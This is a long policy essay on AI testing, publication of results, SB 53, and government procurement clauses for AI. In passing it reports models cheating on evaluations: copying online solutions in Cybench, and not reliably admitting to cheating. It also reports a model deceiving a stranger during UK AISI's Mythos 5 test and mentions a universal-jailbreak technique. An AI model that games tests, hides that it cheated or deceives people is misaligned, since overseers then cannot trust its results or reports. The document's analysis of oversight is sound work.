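Evaluators can publish findings about a developer's internal practices as well as its models. METR's October review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents found gaps, and OpenAI says it has since widened its monitoring.

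### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Other industries have had published quality scores for long enough that researchers can measure the effects. The best-known success comes from Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began giving restaurants a card to display with a hygiene grade of A, B or C. The county's cities made display compulsory at different times. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used the differences in timing to compare restaurants that had to show their grade with those that did not.

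Inspection scores went up, and customers seemed to respond too. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and by less than 1% at those with a B, and it fell by about 1% at those with a C. Scores might have risen because inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, they estimated that the cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

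Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) dispute that estimate in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Illness there would have fallen back afterwards with or without the cards. The researchers found the same apparent benefit when they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

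The cards may still have brought customers to cleaner restaurants, but the reanalysis removes the main evidence that they made people healthier, and with it the best reason to think that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie had data on thousands of restaurants and a comparison group, and an outbreak still seems to have misled them. Nobody has evidence this good for AI, so claims that a published test made a model safer deserve considerable suspicion.

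Report cards on heart surgery went wrong in a different way. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare these two states with states that had no report cards.

Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania began to operate on healthier people. Bypass patients there became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to patients elsewhere, as measured by their hospital spending in the previous year. The states adjusted the death rates in their report cards for how sick each surgeon's patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the adjustment leaves out and turn those patients away. Hospitals did more bypass operations overall. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially among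 sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm on balance, at least in the short run.

### Training for the test

A developer can similarly improve a published score by avoiding the hard cases. Suppose the hospital's agent reads 1,000 letters, of which 100 are complicated. It misses an allergy in five of the complicated letters and one of the simple ones, so its error rate is 0.6%. The supplier then sets it to hand every complicated letter back to a clerk. The agent now makes one error in 900 letters, or about 0.1%, although it reads no better. Handing over difficult letters may be sensible, but the hospital needs to know that clerks still have to process them. A tester can guard against this by publishing both the agent's error rate and the share of letters it completes.

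Developers can also train a model on the test itself. Once a tester has published its 500 letters, a supplier can teach the agent to ignore those particular instructions while leaving it vulnerable to differently worded ones. This can happen by accident, because developers gather training text from the internet and that text may include the letters.

A model with internet access can look up the answers during a test. NIST reports that CAISI read records of models attempting the 40 tasks in Cybench, a published set of hacking puzzles. CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a task with a solution it found online, and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. In SWE-bench Verified, another published test, models have to fix old bugs in real software. The programmers have since fixed those bugs, so a model can sometimes copy the fix from a newer version.

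The problem is wider than these two benchmarks. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit to it. The institute warns that a model may appear to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited the test.

These are strong reasons not to publish every scenario, but weaker reasons to withhold results. A tester could write 100 scenarios, publish 20 chosen at random and keep the other 80 secret. If a model then fails 1% of the published scenarios and 12% of the secret ones, its developer has very probably trained for the test, and the tester can publish that gap. The secret scenarios won't stay secret forever, because the tester has to run them on computers that the developer may control. The tester would need to replace them regularly, which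 makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Testers can also make attacks harder for developers to predict and prepare for by recruiting many people to devise them. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public contest with UK AISI in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (roughly 3%). The organisers released the 44 harmful target behaviours in four waves.

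### Help to attackers, and staged disclosure

Publishing the details of a test does more harm than good only if attackers learn something they would not soon have found themselves, can use it before anyone fixes the flaw, and do damage that outweighs what defenders gain from knowing. The 30 doctored letters easily meet the first two conditions, while the 6% figure alone probably meets none. Someone planning to break into a company's network gains little from learning that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated one with its safeguards off, but might gain a great deal from a list of the weaknesses it used.

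Descriptions of a method are harder to judge. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI's catalogue, *Updates on AISI's work*, describes it as a way to break even the best-defended systems. Defenders need to know that the technique exists, and other researchers need enough detail to test their own models against it. The same catalogue lists an October study of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, leaving the code out of a publication offers less protection than it used to.

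Staged disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. Testers first tell the people who can fix a flaw, then the people it endangers, and finally the public. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish whether or not a fix is ready. The deadline prevents the maker from concealing the flaw indefinitely instead of fixing it.

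UK AISI handled the Mythos 5 incident in stages, as the institute and Järviniemi and colleagues describe.

| Audience | What it received | When |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Notice of what the agents had done on its site | Before 4 August |
| The public | What happened, how often, and under what conditions | 4 August |
| A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic | Unredacted transcripts | During the investigation |
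| A larger group at both organisations | Redacted transcripts | During the investigation |
| The public | The replay method, attack rates, and short excerpts without names | 23 October |
| METR | Transcripts and other access for an independent review | In progress in October |

The public learned of the incident within a week of its discovery, without anyone having to name the project or its maintainer. METR's review will matter because UK AISI was investigating its own mistake and Anthropic was investigating its own model. For the three incidents it reported in July, Anthropic has given METR eight weeks of wide-ranging access, with an option to extend, and has let its employees share confidential information.

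Staging works less well for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a security flaw in a web browser with a few lines of code, which protects everyone who installs the update. Retraining a model may take months, and the new version may still be vulnerable to a slightly different attack. If several developers' models share the flaw, the tester has to tell all of them, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A 90-day deadline could therefore expire before the flaw is fixed. In that case the laboratory could publish its 6% result and advice for hospitals on schedule but hold back the letters until the fix works.

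### Refused access and selective release

Publication may also make developers less willing to cooperate. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, so a developer can't easily keep its models out of a public comparison. But Järviniemi and colleagues needed versions without cyber filters and the full text of each model's reasoning. A developer embarrassed by one report could withhold both next time.

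The Mythos 5 case is mildly reassuring. Anthropic worked closely with UK AISI, published its own analysis on the same day and allowed the institute to publish unfavourable figures about several of its models. But Anthropic's business relies partly on its reputation for caution, so its conduct is a poor guide to what a less safety-minded company would do. Gray Swan kept the 22 models in its 2025 contest anonymous while the contest ran. Anonymity may make it easier for developers to take part, but buyers can't compare their products while it lasts.

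A tester could settle the terms of publication before anyone knows the result. The agreement might give the developer 30 days to point out errors and ask for the removal of dangerous details, but no right to block the conclusion. A developer would at least have to reject those terms before it knew how its model had done, and the tester could publish the refusal.

Governments, like companies, are tempted to release only convenient results. In late 2024 UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2026 CAISI reportedly halted its public reports on AI models. The halt was either partial or temporary, because UK AISI's catalogue has a late-July entry for a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. That assessment found Kimi K3 behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability, a finding the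 US government had little reason to suppress. It doesn't show that CAISI is again free to publish unwelcome results about American models, and the centre's position on those was still unclear in early December.

Some secrecy at CAISI is easy to defend, since its tests may find weaknesses that foreign spies would like to know about. But that mainly justifies withholding methods and harmful outputs, not keeping a hospital from learning that a test took place, which version the centre examined and whether the model passed. As with private audits, announcing each test in advance would at least let outsiders see how much had gone unpublished.

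### What California requires developers to publish

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, takes some of these choices away from developers. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies above the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois's audit law. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

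When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

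Other information goes to the state, not the public. Developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. They have 15 days to tell the office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow the published framework.

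The law therefore makes it harder for a large developer to stay silent, but the developer still writes the summary. SB 53 requires the company to summarise its assessment and acknowledge any outside evaluator's role, but not to publish the evaluator's report, even if the evaluator found serious weaknesses in the model. The ban on misleading statements helps only if somebody who knows about those weaknesses can tell the attorney general, so the law's protection for whistleblowers inside the companies may be as useful as the public reports.

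In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step. They say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two of them have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome, one to Anthropic and one to the Office of Emergency Services.

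California's SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the Mythos 5 incident. The law counts an event as critical mainly if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger during another organisation's test and hurt nobody. The public knows about the incident because UK AISI chose to publish it.

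## How purchase conditions make suppliers easier to check

The main duties in California's disclosure law apply to the largest developers, so they don't cover a small company that sells an AI agent to a hospital. The hospital can still demand information from that company before buying the agent. It can make this a minimum requirement for every supplier or use the information to choose between suppliers.

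A floor is a requirement that suppliers must meet to be eligible. If the hospital considers only agents that have passed an independent test, a supplier without a test result can't win at any price. A discriminator improves a supplier's score but excludes nobody. Suppose the hospital marks bids on price and quality and adds 10 points for a passed test. A tested supplier that scores 78 on price and quality gets a total of 88, which beats an untested supplier with 82 but not one with 90.

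Tillipman, a specialist in government contract law, argues that discriminators, which favour some bids without excluding the rest, are often more powerful at first, because suppliers change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Agencies can later turn the same preference into a floor, a minimum that every bid must meet. Discriminators also suit markets with few sellers. If only one of three suppliers has a test result, a floor that requires one leaves a hospital with a single bidder, who can raise the price. A discriminator keeps all three in the contest and gives the two losers a reason to get tested before the next one.

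### Enforcing a condition

Buyers usually make the seller certify in writing that it meets the condition. A precise certificate is more useful than a general one because it is easier to check. For example, "version 4.2 left out one allergy in 10,000 letters on 3 March" is easier to disprove, if false, than "our agent is safe".

A flow-down term makes the seller pass the condition on to its own suppliers. The hospital's supplier probably rents its model from a frontier developer, so its promises depend on a company that has no contract with the hospital. Tillipman cites a 2026 Department of Energy clause on AI that binds subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a term, a contractor that vouches for a whole product has a reason to require duties such as incident reporting in its contracts for access to the model.

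If the seller breaks the condition, the buyer can withhold payment or end the contract. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can also owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the proceeds. In 2021 the Justice Department promised to use the Act against contractors that fall short on cybersecurity, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

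The defence contractor MORSECORP had rated its own security at 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. When the Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement in 2025, it said an outside consultant had put the true score at −142. The company took almost a year to correct its rating, and did so only after receiving a subpoena.

The Act covers a false statement only if it was "material", meaning roughly that it could have affected the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government's continued payment after it learns of a breach is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that keeps paying for an AI system it knows failed its test therefore weakens any later claim. A hospital spending its own money would have to rely on ordinary contract and fraud law.

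### Statutes, executive action and individual contracts

Tillipman describes three ways the US government can turn a preference about AI into a condition of sale, and the faster ones are harder for outsiders to see.

Congress can write the condition into a statute. Anyone can read the bill and object to it, and a later president can't simply withdraw the law, but the process is slow. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *S 4495 Peters Substitute As Modified*, a 2024 bill on federal use of AI that Congress never passed, would have given officials 15 months after enactment to update the purchasing rules.

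The president can also issue an order, which officials then turn into memos and contract rules. This can take months instead of years, and most of the texts are public, but the next administration can undo them. In September 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, issued a memo on buying AI, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Its rules for AI that affects people's rights or safety applied from December, and its general rules applied to tenders from late March 2025. The Trump administration replaced the memo on 3 April, less than two weeks later.

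Individual contracts are the quickest route. Without any new law or government-wide rule, an agency could give extra points in its next tender to developers that take part in the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409. But if agencies set policy this way, outsiders would have to piece it together from thousands of tenders and contracts, many of which they can't read. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this kind of regulation flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

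### Four precedents

Buyers have already used purchase conditions to change other technology markets. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that supply the Pentagon. SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company protects customer data, spread because private customers asked for it.

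| | First step | When it became binding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | 1998 law, strengthening a weak 1986 version | June 2001 | Almost three years |
| FedRAMP | Memo of December 2011 | June 2012; June 2014 for services already in use | Six months to two and a half years |
| CMMC | 2019 | November 2025 for self-assessments; outside assessments suspended | About six years |
| SOC 2 | 2011 | Never, except where a contract requires it | Not applicable |

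Sellers responded to Section 508 by documenting how far each product met the accessibility standard. Tillipman recounts that other public bodies and companies began asking for the same documents, and that sellers found it cheaper to build accessibility into every copy than to maintain a separate federal version. So people who never dealt with the government also benefited. The size of the effect is uncertain, because other disability laws also gave sellers reasons to make their products accessible.

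The documents are not always accurate. DeLancey (2015), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, tested library products against their sellers' statements and found errors in those statements. The government has also not insisted on full compliance. In an assessment for 2023, the General Services Administration (GSA) found that fewer than 30% of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard.

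The figures on cost and uptake are better for FedRAMP, and most come from GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency. Eight cloud providers estimated that authorisation had cost them $12.4 million in total, with individual estimates from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The providers counted different things, so the range is rough. Twenty-four major agencies had used FedRAMP authorisations 1,478 times by April 2023. FedRAMP had authorised 300 services by then, so each served about five agencies on average. Nine agencies still reported using unauthorised services, more than eight years after the final deadline.

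Some of the providers' spending improved their products. They told GAO they had to update their infrastructure to meet federal security requirements. But FedRAMP has also approved a product that its reviewers could not verify. ProPublica investigated that product, GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. In 2020 reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions. They still lacked the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review.

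A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. A new FedRAMP team restarted the review in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence" in the service's overall security. FedRAMP approved the service that December anyway, largely because several agencies already used it, and included a warning to agencies. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible.

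GSA (2025) reports that the time for a FedRAMP authorisation has since fallen from more than a year to about five weeks, and FedRAMP counts a record 144 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year. The total reached 500 services in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services*. GSA attributes the faster approvals to automation and simpler paperwork, but former staff told ProPublica that the programme, with about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, has become little more than a rubber stamp. We can't tell from the number of approvals which account is right, because careless review would also increase it.

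CMMC added checks to an existing standard. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contractors have had to protect sensitive unclassified information in line with a NIST standard, but the Pentagon mostly relied on their own statements that they complied. Many of them would have needed an outside assessment from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that requirement in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work, and cites an estimate that it would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

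Self-assessments remain in force (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*), but they are not reassuring. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors' scores had reached a record high by August, but that contractors doubted the scores were accurate. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports a similar pattern in two surveys, though the companies that ran them sell compliance services, so they gain if contractors feel unprepared.

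The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the suspension by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security", and she wants continuous checks to replace occasional ones. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of over 1,100 industry responses supported the suspension. Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now know whether contractors followed the rules, and Davies conceded that the Pentagon had not yet solved that problem. By late October, its task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

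The requirement may have had some effect before it became binding. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had a certificate from outside assessors or were still working towards one. The survey came from Redspin, which sells such assessments, and nobody has shown that the certificates led to fewer successful attacks.

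SOC 2 requires neither legislation nor a government reviewer. A company that stores other firms' data gets similar security questions from every large customer, so it can pay an accounting firm to examine its controls once and give each customer the report. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Large customers began asking for these reports before signing, so a start-up without one could lose the sale.

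No public register lists SOC 2 reports, so it is hard to count them or measure their effect on security. The audited company picks and pays the accountant and designs most of the controls itself, which limits what a clean report proves. But the reports give customers some outside evidence about cloud companies they could never have inspected themselves. Hospitals could agree on a common report for AI agents in the same way.

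### Whether buyers are strong enough to demand AI audits

Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements for government purchases in fields such as health and defence. These would specify the assurance level, the risks the audit must cover and the accreditation the auditor needs. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a broader condition in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*. Federal contracts would go only to developers that complete a government-designed evaluation and receive approval to release the model. The review would cover frontier developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

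Both proposals assume that the buyer matters to the seller, can specify what it wants, can tell whether it got that, and will end the deal if it didn't.

By revenue, the US government is a small customer for the largest AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. If both had received the full $200 million in a single year, the total would have been 0.4% of that revenue. This leaves out other agencies and sales through contractors, but even ten times as much federal spending would make up only 4%.

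The government's influence extends beyond its own spending. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that at least 100 customers asked to pause or cancel their contracts with Anthropic after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios also notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's largest technology buyer and that its terms can spread beyond military systems. A failed audit might alarm private customers much less than an official declaration that a company threatens national security. Purchase conditions also can't apply to a developer that sells nothing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise releasing products.

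A smaller supplier may depend on public buyers for most of its income, which gives those buyers more power over it, but it may also be unable to afford the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even an audit at the lowest assurance level costs about as much as the cheaper FedRAMP authorisations. Requiring audits at that level could leave large companies as the only bidders, which the Pentagon feared would happen under CMMC.

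Buyers also struggle to specify what they want. Tillipman (2026) finds that the government has failed to secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial channels. Copying an assurance level into a tender would help, but AI auditors still lack agreed technical standards for their tests. When requirements are vague, sellers can dispute what they have to provide. Microsoft's representative told ProPublica that reviewers always found something missing from its diagrams because there was no standard for such diagrams, but the reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

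Few agencies can check the AI they buy because, according to Tillipman, their purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test environments and access to classified threat information needed to assess a frontier model. Agencies could share a central tester, as they do for cloud security. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform on which agencies test and adopt AI. This is sensible if CAISI has enough staff and agencies can read its findings. Otherwise agencies would still depend on the seller's claims and on assessors the seller pays.

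Buyers have often failed to drop a supplier. FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High while it was still under review, and by the time the reviewers reached a conclusion, rejecting it would have disrupted too much work. Tillipman argues that contractors fight over terms but rarely abandon the government as a customer. But the Pentagon took the risk of losing suppliers seriously enough to suspend its own CMMC requirement. The military reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon was designating the company a risk.

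Frontier AI has even fewer leading suppliers than cloud computing, so refusing one may mean accepting a worse product or none. An agency can improve its position by testing a system before anyone depends on it, keeping a second supplier ready, and using penalties it would be willing to impose, such as withholding a tenth of the payment or restricting a model to low-risk work. Purchase conditions are therefore more likely to help a buyer get information and better terms than to keep an unsafe frontier model off the market.

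### A sample clause

The hospital could put much of this into a page of its contract. The following clause is invented.

> (1) Before first use, the Supplier shall give a tester chosen and paid by the Hospital at least 20 working days' access to the system, its safety settings and its incident log. (2) The Supplier shall tell the Hospital within 72 hours of learning that the system, at any customer, has corrupted a record, disclosed patient data or acted outside its instructions. (3) The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, the safety settings or the system's access to other software. The Hospital may retest the system and keep the earlier version until the new one passes. The Supplier may make urgent security fixes at once, with a retest within 14 days. (4) The Hospital may publish a summary of each test, including the version, outline method and result.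 The Supplier has 15 days to correct errors and identify details that would help an attacker, but may not block the conclusion. (5) The Supplier shall obtain from its own suppliers the rights it needs to meet these terms. If the system fails a test or the Supplier breaks a term, the Hospital may suspend use and payment, and may end the contract without charge after 60 days.

The hospital chooses and pays the tester so that the tester has no reason to please the supplier. The incident log matters because a test lasting a few weeks may miss rare failures that other customers have already seen.

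The second term covers incidents at other hospitals for the same reason. Suppose the agent sends a patient's records to the wrong address once in 100,000 letters. A hospital that handles 400 letters a day would see this error about once every 250 days. A supplier with 50 such customers would see it about once every five days, and could warn all of them after the first case.

Under the third term, a good test result stops applying once the system changes. The right to keep the earlier version stops the supplier from forcing an untested update on the hospital, though the older version may lack useful improvements.

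The fourth term keeps the supplier from hiding a failure, and it lets other hospitals use a test they didn't pay for.

The flow-down in the fifth term will probably be the hardest to obtain. In defence, a large contractor often imposes terms on smaller ones, but here a small supplier would need concessions from a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue. The developer might refuse to let outsiders test its model, or might withdraw an old version on its own schedule. The hospital could settle for testing the complete agent and receiving prompt notice of model changes, or it could prefer suppliers whose model developers offer better terms. If many hospitals used the same clause, developers would have more reason to accept it.

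Buyers who add further demands risk losing the supplier. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, criticises a draft federal clause for combining useful protections, such as testing authority and exit rights, with sourcing mandates and political conditions. A supplier that would accept the hospital's five terms might reject a contract that also addressed unrelated disputes, and the hospital would then have no right to test.

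## What government AI contracts have required so far

The hospital's five terms are invented. Real government AI contracts include some similar terms, but also terms with other purposes, such as protecting confidential data, favouring American suppliers or keeping a chatbot out of politics. Those purposes may be worthwhile, but a term increases oversight capacity only if it helps the buyer find out what a system does, judge whether that is acceptable, or act on that judgement.

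If the hospital forbids its supplier to train models on referral letters, it protects patients' privacy but doesn't learn how often the agent omits an allergy. Requiring the supplier to report weakened safeguards would help the hospital find out, and a right to suspend the agent would help it act on what it learns.

### Three versions of a federal clause

GSA runs contracts through which many other US agencies buy technology. In March 2026 it published a first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft covered any contract for AI capabilities, and much of it concerned data. The government would own everything officials put into a system and everything it produced. Suppliers could not train models on this data, and would have to keep it apart from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended.

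Other terms would have helped agencies check the AI itself. An agency could at any time run its own automated tests on the system its staff used, and the supplier had to provide the tools. If the supplier identified a change that materially weakened safeguards, it had to tell the government within seven days. It also had to make a reasonable effort to give the government at least 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. This comes close to the retesting right in the hospital's contract.

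The draft gave suppliers 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected incident, but it took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law. That definition would clearly cover a stolen password but might not cover an agent that left allergies out of patients' records.

Two terms would have weakened the supplier's own safeguards. One would have licensed the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the other would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier would not have had to retrain its model, but it might have had to remove filters. For example, a filter might stop an AI agent from sending letters that cancel someone's benefits until an official has read them. If the law allowed the agent to send them without review, the agency could have insisted on it. The terms would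 have given the agency more control over the system but no more information about it. Any earlier audit of the commercial version with its filters on would also have become less useful to the agency.

The draft clause appeared just after the government had broken with Anthropic over a similar demand (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). In joint comments with other civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) accused the administration of weaponising procurement to influence what AI companies develop.

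GSA published a much-changed draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it dropped both the bar on refusals and the broad licence. The government could now use a system only for the purposes stated in the contract. The March draft had banned all foreign AI, including individual components, but under the new one suppliers were to "maximize the use of" models under American control.

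A rule about where a model comes from is a crude substitute for checking the model itself. It may keep out a model that a foreign government could secretly alter, but it doesn't measure how often an American model makes errors.

The June draft was stricter about political neutrality. The March draft required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to keep a system truthful and nonpartisan, but the June draft required them to ensure it. No supplier can promise that a model will never give a slanted answer, so this would have exposed honest companies to penalties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points to new protections that required the government to give written notice, explain the basis for its finding and allow time for a remedy before a supplier became liable for the cost of removing its system.

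Technology companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft still criticised the neutrality rules and feared that the clause would shut out open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA issued the final version at the end of September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule.

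| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those in which the government buys a language-model product that handles its data |
| Refusals based on supplier's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Maximise use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control rules, with relief for fully open models and open-source components |
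| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | Supplier must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | Seller answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Testing by the government | At any time | At any time, unannounced | Right kept |
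| Supplier's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The final version also lets the government suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

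The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes another 72-hour duty, which requires suppliers to report a material violation of the clause. A breach of the data rules could qualify, but poor model performance that breaks no term would not.

Neither Will nor Wiley reports that suppliers must test a model for safety before selling it. The government may run such tests but doesn't have to, and few agencies have the staff to do it well. An agency that never measured a model's safeguards also can't easily tell whether a reduction reported under the seven-day notice matters.

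The narrower flow-down reflects Nvidia's argument over the summer that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data, not whoever developed the model. This is reasonable for privacy, because a developer that never receives government data can't leak it. It works less well for safety, because if a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's developer handles no government data and owes the agency nothing under the clause, even if it knows of a serious flaw.

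The change in the neutrality rules brought the most relief. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who had criticised the first draft, responded "Hallelujah" and called the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Suppliers must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. The EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing models for bias but worried that "ideological content" could mean whatever officials wanted.

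### Neutrality as a condition of payment

GSA took the neutrality rules from an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Memo M-26-04 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies how to apply the order. Since December 2025, agencies have had to include two principles in every new tender for a large language model. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not manipulate its answers to favour a dogma, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

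An agency must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and at least one "card", a document that describes the model, the whole system or the training data. Cards usually list known risks and test scores, so agencies receive some safety information as a by-product. For a riskier use, an agency can also ask for the instructions that shape a model's answers, the results of tests for bias and details of red teaming. But the memo tells agencies to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles, so an agency would need another basis for asking whether an AI agent leaks medical records.

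Neutrality is at least partly measurable. In a "prompt-pair" test, an evaluator asks the same question twice and changes only the political side. Suppose a model agrees to write speeches praising 480 of 500 politicians from one party but only 300 of 500 from the other. That result is useful to the agency, but M-26-04 sets no pass mark, so the agency must decide how large a gap is acceptable.

Merve Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before using an option to extend it. A three-year contract signed in November 2025 with no extension option could therefore run its full term unchanged. The memo also exempts national security systems and will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

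M-26-04 has a strong enforcement mechanism. Agencies should state in their contracts that its requirements are material to eligibility and payment. That wording makes it easier to end a contract for default, and could help the government bring a claim under the False Claims Act if a supplier lied about neutrality.

The Department of Energy put this into practice in May 2026 with an acquisition letter, a set of binding instructions to its contracting officers. The letter has the same title as OMB's memo but is much more demanding. Before inviting bids, officials must assess an AI system's likely effects on privacy, security and civil rights, and decide how people will oversee it. Tenders should state minimum levels of accuracy. Before a system goes into use, it must be tested for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness, although the letter doesn't require an independent tester.

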